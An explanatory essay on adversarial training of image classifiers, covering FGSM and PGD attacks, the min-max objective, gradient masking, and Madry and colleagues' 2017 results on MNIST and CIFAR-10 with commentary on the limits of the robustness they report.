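# Adversarial training with randomly started iterative attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the limits of the robustness it gives

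## Adversarial examples, the iterated attack and how a network is trained against it

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model on inputs that a real or simulated attacker has altered to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take in a picture's pixel values and return a label such as "seven" or "frog". An ordinary classifier can label nearly all of its test pictures correctly and still go wrong when every pixel changes in value by an amount that a person would hardly notice. A picture slightly altered on purpose to make the classifier get it wrong is called an adversarial example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its best-known form. They made the altered pictures with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many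 small steps from a random starting point, and tested the resulting networks on two standard collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They treated finding one as an optimisation problem, in which they looked for the smallest change to an image that would make the network return a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. Solving this exactly for a neural network would take too long, so they approximated the answer with L-BFGS, a general-purpose numerical optimiser. This produced an adversarial example for every image and every network they tried. Random noise did far less damage. On handwritten digits, a network still labelled 51% of images correctly after the addition of noise with a standard deviation of 1 (on a scale where a pixel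 runs from 0 to 1), which made the images hardly readable. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The networks are therefore vulnerable to changes in particular directions, which random noise rarely hits.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that an image made to fool one network often fools another, even one with a different number of layers or one trained on different data. With two small networks of the same type, images made to fool one caused an error rate of 6.6% in the other, and the rate was 20.3% when the roles were swapped.

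### Images, limits and what the attacker knows

MNIST consists of 28-by-28-pixel grey-scale images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 consists of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A classifier receives an MNIST image as a list of 784 numbers and a CIFAR-10 image as a list of 3,072, because each colour pixel has three values.

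An attacker who may change an image without limit can replace a 3 with an 8, and then the classifier has made no mistake. Any test therefore needs a perturbation limit, written ε, and a norm, meaning a rule for measuring the size of a change. Four norms matter here. For a change of (0.3, −0.4, 0) to a three-pixel image they give:

- ℓ∞, the largest change to any one pixel: 0.4
- ℓ2, the ordinary Euclidean length: 0.5
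- ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes: 0.7
- ℓ0, the number of pixels changed: 2 (strictly speaking not a norm, though everyone uses the name)

The choice of norm determines which perturbations are allowed. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 on MNIST lets the attacker shift all 784 pixels at once, for an ℓ2 length of up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. Turning a single pixel from black to white has an ℓ2 length of only 1 but breaks the ℓ∞ limit. Mądry and colleagues trained with ℓ∞ limits of 0.3 for MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, and 8 for CIFAR-10, where they run from 0 to 255. These limits are 30% and about 3% of the pixel range, respectively. The larger limit is workable on MNIST because its pixels are close to binary, and people can still read a digit after a fairly large shift. The limit must stay below 0.5, since at 0.5 the attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey.

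A threat model (the statement of what an attacker may do) also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the network's weights and gradients. A transfer attack needs neither, because the attacker trains a substitute network, builds adversarial examples against it and tries them on the target. A decision-based attack uses only the label that the target returns, usually by starting from an image that the target already misclassifies and gradually moving it towards the original. White-box access is in principle the hardest test for a defence, since a white-box attacker can also use the other two attacks.

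### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is easiest to see on a linear classifier of two-pixel images. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the score is positive. With weights (2, −1) and image (0.6, 0.4), the score is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, so the output is yes. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε = 0.3. Because the pixels contribute separately to the score, the attacker lowers it most by moving each pixel the full 0.3 against the sign of its weight. The first pixel goes down and the second goes up, which gives the image (0.3, 0.7). The score is now 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so the output changes to no.

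For any weights w, the worst change within the ℓ∞ limit is −ε · sign(w), which lowers the score by ε times the ℓ1 norm of w, here 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that for n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, the drop is εmn. The drop grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε, so many tiny changes to a high-dimensional input can add up to a large change in the score.

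*Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) shows that the worst change is different under the other norms. With an ℓ2 limit, the attacker moves along the weight vector, and in the example a limit of 0.3 lowers the score by 0.3 × √5, or 0.67. With an ℓ1 limit, the attacker puts the whole change on the pixel with the largest weight, which lowers the score by 0.6. Neither drop is enough to flip the label, so whether an attack with a limit of 0.3 succeeds depends on the norm.

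A neural network is not linear, but its gradient gives the best linear approximation close to any given image. The quantity to approximate is the loss, a number that is large when the network's answer is bad. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. The network produces one raw score per class, a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum. The cross-entropy loss is then minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class: close to zero when the network is confident and right, and without upper bound when it is confident and wrong. The attacker wants this loss to go up, so FGSM takes one full step in the direction of the sign of its gradient:

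```
x' = x + ε · sign( ∇x L(θ, x, y) )
```

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss, and ∇x L the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each pixel.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation within the limit ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of digits attacked at the same ε. They took the success of such a crude method as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly.

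That explanation has not held up well. Many networks are piecewise linear, so one can count how many linear pieces a path crosses. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the straight path from an image to its FGSM version tends to cross more pieces than a path in a random direction, which is the opposite of what near-linearity predicts. FGSM still works as an attack, but the gradient at the original image can be very different from the gradient at the end of a full-length step. This is a good reason to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

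### Many small steps

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) described an iterated version of FGSM that they named the basic iterative method. It starts at the original image, takes a small FGSM step, clips any pixel that has changed by more than the allowed limit, computes a new gradient and repeats. They moved each pixel by 1 on the 0 to 255 scale at every step, and took ten steps for a limit of 8. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the attack fooled a classifier more often than FGSM at limits below 48, and its finer changes left the picture intact.

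PGD is nearly the same procedure. One update is

```
x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign( ∇x L(θ, x(t), y) ) )
```

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ limit that only means clipping each pixel. Take a pixel that began at 0.6 under a limit of 0.3, so that it may lie between 0.3 and 0.9. If it now stands at 0.895 and a step of 0.01 takes it to 0.905, the projection puts it back at 0.9. A pixel that began at 0.9 may go no higher than 1, because it must also remain a legal pixel value. For an ℓ2 limit the projection shrinks the whole change until its length is ε, and Mądry and colleagues then step along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, instead of along its sign.

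PGD adds a random start to the basic iterative method. It begins at a random point in the allowed set, chosen by shifting each pixel of the original image by its own random amount between −ε and ε.

The step size and the number of steps have to be chosen together, because their product limits how far the attack can move a pixel. In training on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01, which can move a pixel by at most 0.4. The allowed interval can be as wide as 0.6, and in that case a pixel that starts at one end cannot reach the other. For some of their later tests they used 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, a total of 2.5ε, so that the attack could reach either end of the interval from any starting point.

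### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the average:

```
minimise over θ:   E(x,y) [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
```

E is the average over images and labels, and S is the set of allowed changes δ. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the worst allowed change to an image for given weights, while the trainer uses the outer minimization to look for weights for which even that change does little harm.

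This objective has the advantage that it does not depend on a particular attack. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed change fools the network on that image, whatever method the attacker uses. But nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a network of useful size. PGD returns the loss at one allowed point, and the true maximum may be higher. Mądry calls this the key caveat in *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, his slides on the same work. He and his colleagues had checked the reliability of their attacks only from the "first order" perspective, that is, against attacks that use gradients, and much better attacks might exist that gradient methods cannot easily find.

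One training step on a batch of m images, with K attack steps of size α and a learning rate η, runs as follows:

```
draw images x_1 ... x_m with labels y_1 ... y_m
for each image x_i:
    x' = x_i + random shift, each pixel uniform in [-ε, ε]
    clip x' to legal pixel values
    repeat K times:
        g  = gradient of L(θ, x', y_i) with respect to x'
        x' = x' + α · sign(g)
        clip x' to [x_i - ε, x_i + ε] and to legal pixel values
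    store x' as x'_i
G = average over i of the gradient of L(θ, x'_i, y_i)
    with respect to θ, holding each x'_i fixed
θ = θ - η · G
```

The attack always runs against the current weights, so the adversarial examples change as the network does. Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training takes roughly 41 times as much computation with K = 40, and roughly eight times as much with the K = 7 that Mądry and colleagues use for CIFAR-10.

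Very little of this was new in 2017. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into training, drawing them from a pool that they kept refreshing. This reduced a small network's error on ordinary digits to below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% using dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting. They generated the examples with L-BFGS, which was too slow for much more training of this kind. FGSM was much faster, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to train on an equal mix of the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images made against the current weights. Huang and colleagues wrote down the min-max objective for general losses and norms, though they approximated the inner maximum with one linear step. Mądry and colleagues trace objectives of this kind to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

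Training on an iterated attack had also been tried before, without success. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio replaced half of each ImageNet batch with adversarial examples. Training on one-step examples gave robustness to one-step attacks. Training on iterated examples gave no robustness and considerably reduced accuracy on clean images, and they suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. Mądry and colleagues did get resistance to iterated attacks, on much smaller images and with networks that they had deliberately made larger. They contributed less through any one ingredient than by showing that a random start, many steps, enough capacity and replacing every clean image in the batch work in combination.

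### Why the gradient at the attacked image

The weight update in the pseudocode holds every attacked image fixed, as if it were ordinary training data, even though the worst change to each image depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives conditions under which this is justified.

The worst-case loss on one image, φ(θ), is the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over the allowed δ. If the allowed set is closed and bounded, and the loss is differentiable in θ for every δ with a gradient that varies continuously with both θ and δ, then φ has a slope in every direction h. This slope is the largest value of h · ∇θ L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ that attain the maximum. If only one δ attains it, φ is differentiable, and its gradient is the gradient of the loss with δ held fixed at that value, even though the maximizing δ may change with θ.

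The earlier linear classifier illustrates this. Its worst-case score is w · x − ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of the weights. The gradient of this score with respect to the weights is x − ε · sign(w) = (0.3, 0.7), which is exactly the attacked image. Raising the first weight from 2 to 2.1 therefore raises the worst-case score by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, from −0.1 to −0.07. Using the gradient at the clean image, (0.6, 0.4), would give a predicted increase of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, twice the actual one.

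Real networks break the theorem's assumptions in more than one way. They contain ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, and max-pooling units, which keep only the largest of a group of values. Both have kinks where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks make up a set of measure zero, so in practice training will never land on one. A result from Huang and colleagues supports this argument. It requires differentiability only almost everywhere, plus a bound on how fast the worst-case loss can change, and it gives the same formula almost everywhere.

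A more serious problem is that PGD finds local maxima, while the theorem is about global ones. Mądry and colleagues answer that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region around it, so a step on the weights lowers the worst-case loss within that region. This is true, but it is a much weaker guarantee, because the loss at a higher maximum elsewhere in the allowed set can stay the same or even rise.

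Ties between maximisers also cause problems. The theorem guarantees that stepping against a nonzero gradient at a maximiser lowers the worst-case loss only where the maximiser is unique. A corollary in an appendix by Mądry and colleagues omits this condition and makes the claim for any maximiser. A counterexample is the loss δθ, with δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is |θ|, and at θ = 0 every δ attains it. The gradient at δ = 1 is 1, but a step in the opposite direction increases |θ|. Exact ties should be rare during training, but near-ties may not be. With steps of finite size, near-ties can also cause the worst-case loss to rise, because a step can lower one peak while raising a neighbouring one.

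The remaining argument is empirical. During training, the loss on PGD examples fell steadily on both datasets, which is good evidence that the procedure optimises some objective. But because the loss was measured only on examples that PGD found, its decrease does not show how far the true worst-case loss fell.

### Random start and random restarts

With a random start, PGD begins a run at a random point in the allowed set. Random restarts are several such runs on the same image, and the tester counts the image as correctly classified only if every run fails. Mądry and colleagues use one new random start each time training visits an image, and use restarts only for evaluation. They do this because training passes over the data many times anyway, so the image will get a new start on the next visit. Using twenty restarts per visit would also multiply the attack's computation by twenty.

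Restarting the attack from different random points makes it more likely to find the highest loss, as a one-pixel example shows. Let the loss be |δ| + 0.5δ for δ between −0.3 and 0.3. The loss is 0 at δ = 0 and rises in both directions, to 0.45 at δ = 0.3 and 0.15 at δ = −0.3. Gradient steps only go uphill, so the half of random starts that fall left of zero end at the lower peak. If the classifier errs only where the loss is above 0.3, a single run misses the error half of the time, and a vulnerable image is counted as safe. With r independent runs, the chance of missing the higher peak is 2⁻ʳ, or about one in a million for 20 runs.

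A miss matters less in training than in evaluation. In training, the attack would find the higher peak on every second visit to the image, on average, and the network would learn from it then, although the surface being searched changes between visits as the weights are updated. In evaluation the weights are fixed and one successful change is enough to count the image as an error, so a miss makes the reported accuracy too high.

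The one-in-a-million chance of missing the higher peak in 20 runs assumes that half of the starting points lead to it. If only 1% do, all 20 runs will miss it 82% of the time. In experiments on real networks, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a few test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. This is evidence against high peaks that are easy to miss, but it cannot rule out very narrow ones.

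### The margin loss and gradient masking

Cross-entropy can give an attacker a poor gradient when the network is very confident in the correct class. Suppose the logits for three classes are 20, 2 and 1, and the first class is correct. Its probability differs from 1 by about two parts in a hundred million. The loss is almost flat, and the gradient can be so small that rounding errors distort it or reduce it to zero. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) gives this vanishing gradient as the reason Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner replaced cross-entropy in their attacks.

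Their margin loss, often called the Carlini-Wagner loss, works on the logits directly. When the attacker will accept any wrong label, it is the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. In the example it is 2 − 20 = −18, and the classifier errs once it rises above zero. Raising the second logit by 1 raises this loss by 1, however confident the network is. The original attack aimed at a chosen label. It looked for the smallest change that works by minimising the squared length of the change plus a multiple of a margin term, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out. Mądry and colleagues instead keep the limit on the change fixed and run PGD on the margin loss, which is what "CW" means in their results.

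Changing the loss fixes one case of a wider problem called gradient masking, in which the gradients mislead the attack and make the network look more robust than it is. The gradients may be zero, or they may point away from changes that would succeed. For example, a network's first layer might output zero for any pixel below 0.5. If a pixel has the value 0.1, small changes to it have no effect, so the gradient there is zero and does not lead PGD to move the pixel if the attack starts nearby. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, the pixel can reach only 0.4, so the network really is immune to changes in it. Under an ℓ2 limit of 1, the attacker could raise this one pixel to 0.9 and pass the threshold, but the zero gradient masks this from PGD.

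Mądry and colleagues found filters of this kind in their own MNIST network. In a revised version of the paper, they give these filters as the likely reason PGD had overstated the network's resistance to ℓ2 changes. A decision-based attack exposed the problem. This type of attack uses no gradients, so misleading gradients do not affect it.

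## The 2017 MNIST model

The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST is small enough that they could inspect most of its weights by eye. It starts with two convolutional layers, the first with 32 filters and the second with 64. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that slides across an image. At each position it multiplies the pixels underneath by its weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a ReLU. This produces a new image, called a channel. Each convolutional layer is followed by max-pooling over 2-by-2 blocks. The network then has a fully connected layer of 1,024 units, each of which takes in every value from the layer before, followed by the ten logits.

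### Training

Training used PGD with a random start, ε = 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm, and 40 steps of 0.01. The steps can move a pixel by at most 0.4 in total. If a grey pixel has the full 0.6-wide interval, a third of random starts are too far from a given end to reach it. This matters less on MNIST than it might on other datasets, because most MNIST pixels are black or white. A black pixel can only range from 0 to 0.3 and a white one from 0.7 to 1, and 40 steps are enough to cross either interval.

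Training took about 100,000 weight updates, or about 4.1 million forward and backward passes including the attack steps. By the end, the network classified every training image correctly under PGD at ε = 0.3. Mądry and colleagues take this as evidence that the optimisation problem is tractable, and it is good evidence for the training images. The same kind of attack still caused errors on test images, so the remaining weakness was mostly a failure to generalise.

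### Results at the training limit

With ordinary training, the same architecture classified 99.2% of test images correctly, and FGSM at ε = 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 6.4%. The accuracy of another ordinarily trained network of the same size fell to 3.9% under FGSM and to zero under 40-step PGD.

The table gives the accuracy Mądry and colleagues measured after adversarial training, again at ε = 0.3. "Starts" is the number of random starts per image. The "copy" is a second network trained the same way from different initial weights.

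| Attack | Steps | Starts | Network attacked to make the images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | The network itself | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | The network itself | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | The network itself | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | The network itself | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | The network itself | 89.3% |
| PGD, targeted | 40 | 1 | The network itself | 92.7% |
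| PGD, margin loss | 40 | 1 | The network itself | 94.0% |
| PGD, margin loss, high confidence | 40 | 1 | The network itself | 93.9% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | Copy | 96.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | Copy | 96.0% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | Copy | 95.7% |
| PGD, margin loss | 40 | 1 | Copy | 97.0% |
| PGD, margin loss, high confidence | 40 | 1 | Copy | 96.4% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | Different architecture | 95.4% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | Different architecture | 96.4% |
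| PGD, margin loss, high confidence | – | – | Different architecture | 95.7% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or about 40 of the 10,000 test images, and raised accuracy under 40-step PGD from zero to 93.2%. No plausible flaw in the attack settings would account for all of that increase.

The exact level of robustness is less certain. Strengthening the attack from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts took 50 times as much computation and lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, to 89.3%. Accuracy was still falling at the strongest setting, since 1.1 of those points came from increasing the steps from 40 to 100 with 20 starts. So 89.3% is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to push it lower in a public attack challenge.

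Madry et al. had reason to expect that nobody would push the model's accuracy under attack much lower, because their repeated PGD runs ended at tightly clustered losses. The runs ended at points about as far apart as two random points in the allowed set. The loss dipped along the straight line between two such points but stayed well above the loss at a random point. They therefore conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not find a much higher loss than PGD does.

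I think the table should be read with some caution. Twenty starts of 40-step PGD fooled the network on about 280 more images than a single start did. Runs with similar losses can differ in whether the network classifies an image correctly, so clustered losses do not mean that one run is enough.

The targeted attack, which pushes the image towards one particular wrong label, fooled the network on about 50 more images than ordinary PGD with the same number of steps and starts, so ordinary PGD must have missed at least that many vulnerable images. The margin loss did slightly worse than cross-entropy, so there is no sign that vanishing cross-entropy gradients inflated the result. The high-confidence version, which keeps pushing after the label has changed until the wrong logit leads by 50, made almost no difference.

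### Transfer attacks

Attacks built on other networks did much less damage than the strongest white-box attack, and the model's accuracy never fell below 95.4%. Ordinarily trained networks are far more vulnerable to these attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained two such networks from different initial weights, and PGD images made against one reduced the other's accuracy to 26.0%. With twice as many filters in each convolutional layer, accuracy was 35.0%. For pairs trained on FGSM images, it was 54.1% at the smaller size and 60.6% at the larger.

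They concluded that adversarial images transfer less well between networks that are larger or were trained against a stronger attack. They also found that the gradients of two FGSM-trained networks were less similar than those of two ordinary ones. This would explain part of the difference, since a transfer attack relies on both networks being vulnerable to changes in similar directions. But each of these figures comes from a single pair of networks, so the gap between 26% and 35% could partly be chance.

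In the table, FGSM images made against a different architecture reduced accuracy to 95.4%, slightly lower than the 95.6% from FGSM on the network's own gradients. A transfer attack that is stronger than the equivalent white-box attack can be a symptom of gradient masking. The evidence for masking is weak here, because the difference is only 20 images and white-box PGD lowers accuracy clearly more than every transfer attack.

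### Network size

To find out how large a network has to be, Mądry and colleagues began with one that had 2 filters in the first layer, 4 in the second and 64 fully connected units. They doubled all three numbers four times, reaching 32, 64 and 1,024, the size of the main network. At each size they trained one network on clean images, one on FGSM images and one on PGD images, with ε = 0.3 for both attacks.

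Under PGD training, larger networks had lower loss on attacked images. Small networks ended up predicting the same digit for every image, even though networks of that size could learn to classify clean digits accurately.

A network that gives each digit a probability of 10% regardless of the image has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, on every image. An attacker cannot raise this loss by changing the pixels. If a small network cannot get its average loss on attacked images below 2.3, a constant answer is the best solution it can reach, and training can end there. This answer is right on only about one image in ten, but every batch consists entirely of attacked images, so the training objective does not separately reward accuracy on clean images.

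Mądry and colleagues explain geometrically why a robust network needs to be large. In two dimensions, a straight line may be enough to separate two groups of points. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the whole square around each point has to lie on the correct side of the boundary. A line that separates the points may cut through some of the squares, and a boundary that avoids them has to be more complicated.

This account is sensible, but the experiment does not rule out another explanation. A network can fail because it is too small to represent a robust classifier, or because training does not find one that it could represent. The main network ended up using only three of its 32 first-layer filters (see the next part), and the second-smallest network already had four, so the number of first-layer filters in the finished classifier was probably not the bottleneck. The bottleneck may be in the later layers,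 or a larger network may start with more filters that training can turn into useful ones.

Among networks trained only on clean images, larger ones also resisted one-step attacks slightly better, especially at small values of ε. This gain was far smaller than the gain from PGD training.

### What the network learned

Mądry and colleagues compared an ordinarily trained network with two adversarially trained ones that differed only in their initial random weights. In both adversarially trained networks, only three of the 32 first-layer filters were active, and each of these had a single non-zero weight. A filter with one weight does not combine neighbouring pixels at all. It multiplies each pixel by a constant, and together with the bias and the ReLU it computes

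```
ReLU(αx − β)
```

where x is the pixel value and α and β are constants. The result is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line.

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, this is the threshold from the gradient masking example. Raising a pixel of 0.1 by the full 0.3 gives ReLU(−0.1) = 0, and the gradient is also zero. The same holds for any pixel that starts below 0.2. In general, the filter is immune to changes in pixels below β/α − ε. Mądry and colleagues write this bound as β − ε, which is correct only when α = 1.

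Tramèr and Boneh, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), measured the three filters in one of the two networks. They are approximately

```
ReLU(0.60 · (x − 0.3))
ReLU(1.34 · (x − 0.3))
ReLU(0.86 · (x − 0.7))
```

The thresholds are 0.3 and 0.7, or ε and 1 − ε. Within the training limit, a black pixel can rise to 0.3 at most, where all three filters still give zero. A white pixel can fall to 0.7 at most, where the first filter gives 0.60 × 0.4 = 0.24, compared with 0.42 for the unaltered pixel. The first filter alone therefore separates black pixels from white ones under any attack within the limit.

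These thresholds may also explain how the network behaves at other limits. For ε below 0.3, accuracy under PGD was at least as high as at 0.3. Just above 0.3 it dropped sharply, and Mądry and colleagues suggest that the thresholds are tuned to the exact limit used in training. At ε = 0.4, for example, a black pixel can rise to 0.4 and give an output of 0.06 in the first filter, while a white pixel can fall to 0.6 and give only 0.18. A single black pixel can still be told from a single white one, but most of an MNIST image is black background, so the attacker can switch on hundreds of these small outputs at once, and the later layers were not trained on such inputs.

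Zero gradients are usually a reason to distrust a PGD result, but Tramèr and Boneh argue that they do little harm within the ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. Most pixels start at 0 or 1 and stay between 0 and 0.3 or between 0.7 and 1, so an attack rarely switches one of the strong filters on or off, and PGD can easily follow the loss. For a black pixel, the gradient through these filters is correctly zero, because the attacker has nothing to gain from them. The filters do mislead PGD under norms that allow large changes to a few pixels.

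Their argument covers most pixels, but not the grey ones at the edges of a stroke. The attack can raise a pixel from 0.2 to 0.5, past the first threshold, but PGD gets almost no gradient from it while it stays below 0.3. A random start puts this pixel above 0.3 one time in three. This may partly explain why 20 starts found so many more errors than one.

The number of threshold filters is not a reliable measure of gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) inspects similar MNIST networks, also with 32 first-layer filters, and finds no consistent relation between the number of threshold filters and either accuracy or masking. A network with more of them sometimes did better against decision-based attacks than one with fewer.

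The second layer's weights were sparser than in the ordinary network and covered a wider range, and only the filters connected to the three active channels mattered. The output layer's weights looked much the same as in the ordinary network, but its biases differed. An output bias is a constant that the network adds to a digit's logit for every image. In both adversarially trained networks, the biases were far from equal, and they favoured and disfavoured the same digits to a similar degree. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are especially easy to attack and that the network learned to predict them less readily. The biases in their plot run from roughly 0.05 to 0.175. A difference of 0.125 between two logits changes the odds between two digits by a factor of only about 1.13, so the biases can change the prediction only when the logits are already close.

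A threshold on the input is probably not enough to make an MNIST classifier robust. Mądry and colleagues tried to build these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack fooled the resulting networks on every test image. They do not show that no hand-built design could work, but the failure is consistent with the arithmetic above. Even with a threshold of 0.3, the attacker can reduce a white pixel's output from 0.42 to 0.24 and alter the grey edges of a stroke, and later layers have to tolerate those changes.

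### The conclusion Mądry and colleagues drew

Mądry and colleagues concluded that "deep neural networks can be made resistant to adversarial attacks". They called their MNIST networks "very robust", with high accuracy against "a wide range of powerful adversaries and large perturbations", and hoped that adversarially robust deep learning "may be within current reach". In the revised version, they limited the MNIST claim to adversaries with an ℓ∞ bound, the kind they had trained against and tested most thoroughly. They said their CIFAR-10 networks had not yet reached the same level.

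## The 2017 CIFAR-10 model and its cost in ordinary accuracy

The photographs in CIFAR-10 were much harder to defend than the digits in MNIST. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a narrow and a wide version of a residual network, a deep convolutional network built from small units that each compute a correction and add it to their own input. The wide version has 16 filters in its first layer, then 160, 320 and 640 in successive groups of residual units. Most of its layers have ten times as many filters as those of the narrow version. During training they randomly cropped and mirrored the images, a common way to add variety to a fixed dataset.

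The training attack was PGD with a random start, ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, and seven steps of size 2. These steps can move a pixel value by at most 14, and its allowed range is 16 wide, so one random start in eight is too far from a given end of the range to reach it.

### Results at the training limit

The table gives the wide network's accuracy after adversarial training, with every attack limited to ε = 8. The "copy" is again a second network trained the same way, and the "ordinary copy" is the same architecture trained on clean images only.

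| Attack | Steps | Network attacked to make the images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 1 | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD | 7 | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD | 20 | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, margin loss | 30 | The network itself | 46.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | Copy | 67.0% |
| PGD | 7 | Copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, margin loss | 30 | Copy | 78.7% |
| FGSM | 1 | Ordinary copy | 85.6% |
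| PGD | 7 | Ordinary copy | 86.0% |

With ordinary training, the wide network had 95.2% accuracy on clean images and 3.5% under 20-step PGD. Adversarial training therefore raised accuracy under attack by about 42 points and lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. The clean error rate rose from 4.8% to 12.7%, or 790 more errors on the 10,000 test images, compared with about 40 more on MNIST.

Mądry and colleagues called the robustness significant, given how powerful iterated attacks are, but "still far from satisfactory". An attacker who can shift each pixel by only about 3% of its range, a tenth of the shift allowed on MNIST, still fools the network on more than half of the photographs. The 45.8% figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Increasing the attack from 7 steps to 20 lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. Other settings they tried did not lower it much further, but a different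 kind of attack might.

The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy declined smoothly as the perturbation limit rose above the one used in training, without the sudden drop that occurred on MNIST just above ε = 0.3.

### Narrow and wide networks

Mądry and colleagues expected larger networks to improve these results, but their own comparison gives mixed support. The last column is the average cross-entropy loss on the training images, which are attacked for adversarial training and clean for standard training.

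| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.00357 |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 0.00371 |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

Widening the adversarially trained network added 7.9 points of clean accuracy but only 2.1 points of accuracy under 20-step PGD. Under attack, the narrow network still correctly classified 55% of the images it had classified correctly when clean, compared with 52% for the wide network. Widening did reduce the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, from 13.3 points to 7.9.

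The training losses suggest why robustness improved so little. A loss of 1.11 corresponds to a typical probability of about 33% for the correct class, so the narrow network could not fit the attacked training images. The wide network's loss of 0.0218 corresponds to about 98%, so it fit them almost completely, yet it still misclassified half of the test images under the same seven-step attack. Its main weakness was a failure to generalise, which also occurred on MNIST but to a far smaller degree. More capacity alone would not obviously fix this, and later work on CIFAR-10 also turned to additional data.

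### Transfer attacks

Adversarial images made against an ordinary network barely lower the adversarially trained network's accuracy, from 87.3% on clean images to 86.0%. Images made against an adversarially trained copy lower it to 64.2%. Anyone who tests a defence with a transfer attack should therefore build the attack on a network trained with the same defence.

Mądry and colleagues concluded, as they had on MNIST, that greater capacity makes attacks transfer less well, but the CIFAR-10 results make this doubtful. When PGD images made on one PGD-trained network were tested on another, accuracy was 57.7% for narrow networks and 64.2% for wide ones, but the wide networks also had higher clean accuracy. As a share of clean accuracy, the two figures are nearly equal, at 73% and 74%. Between ordinarily trained networks, attacks transferred better at the wide size, leaving 0.0% accuracy compared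 with 6.6% at the narrow size.

That 0.0% may be a sign of gradient masking, because white-box PGD with the same number of steps left the ordinary wide network at 4.1%. A plausible cause is that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes when a network is very confident, which would make the white-box attack on the ordinary network slightly too weak. The adversarially trained network shows no such sign, since white-box attacks lower its accuracy much more than transferred ones do.

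### A task in which robustness must cost accuracy

The drop from 95.2% to 87.3% may be a weakness of adversarial training, or it may be unavoidable with any method. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that it may be unavoidable. With a narrow residual network on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell as the training limit rose, from 92.2% with ordinary training to 89.6% at ε = 2, 86.5% at ε = 4 and 79.6% at ε = 8.

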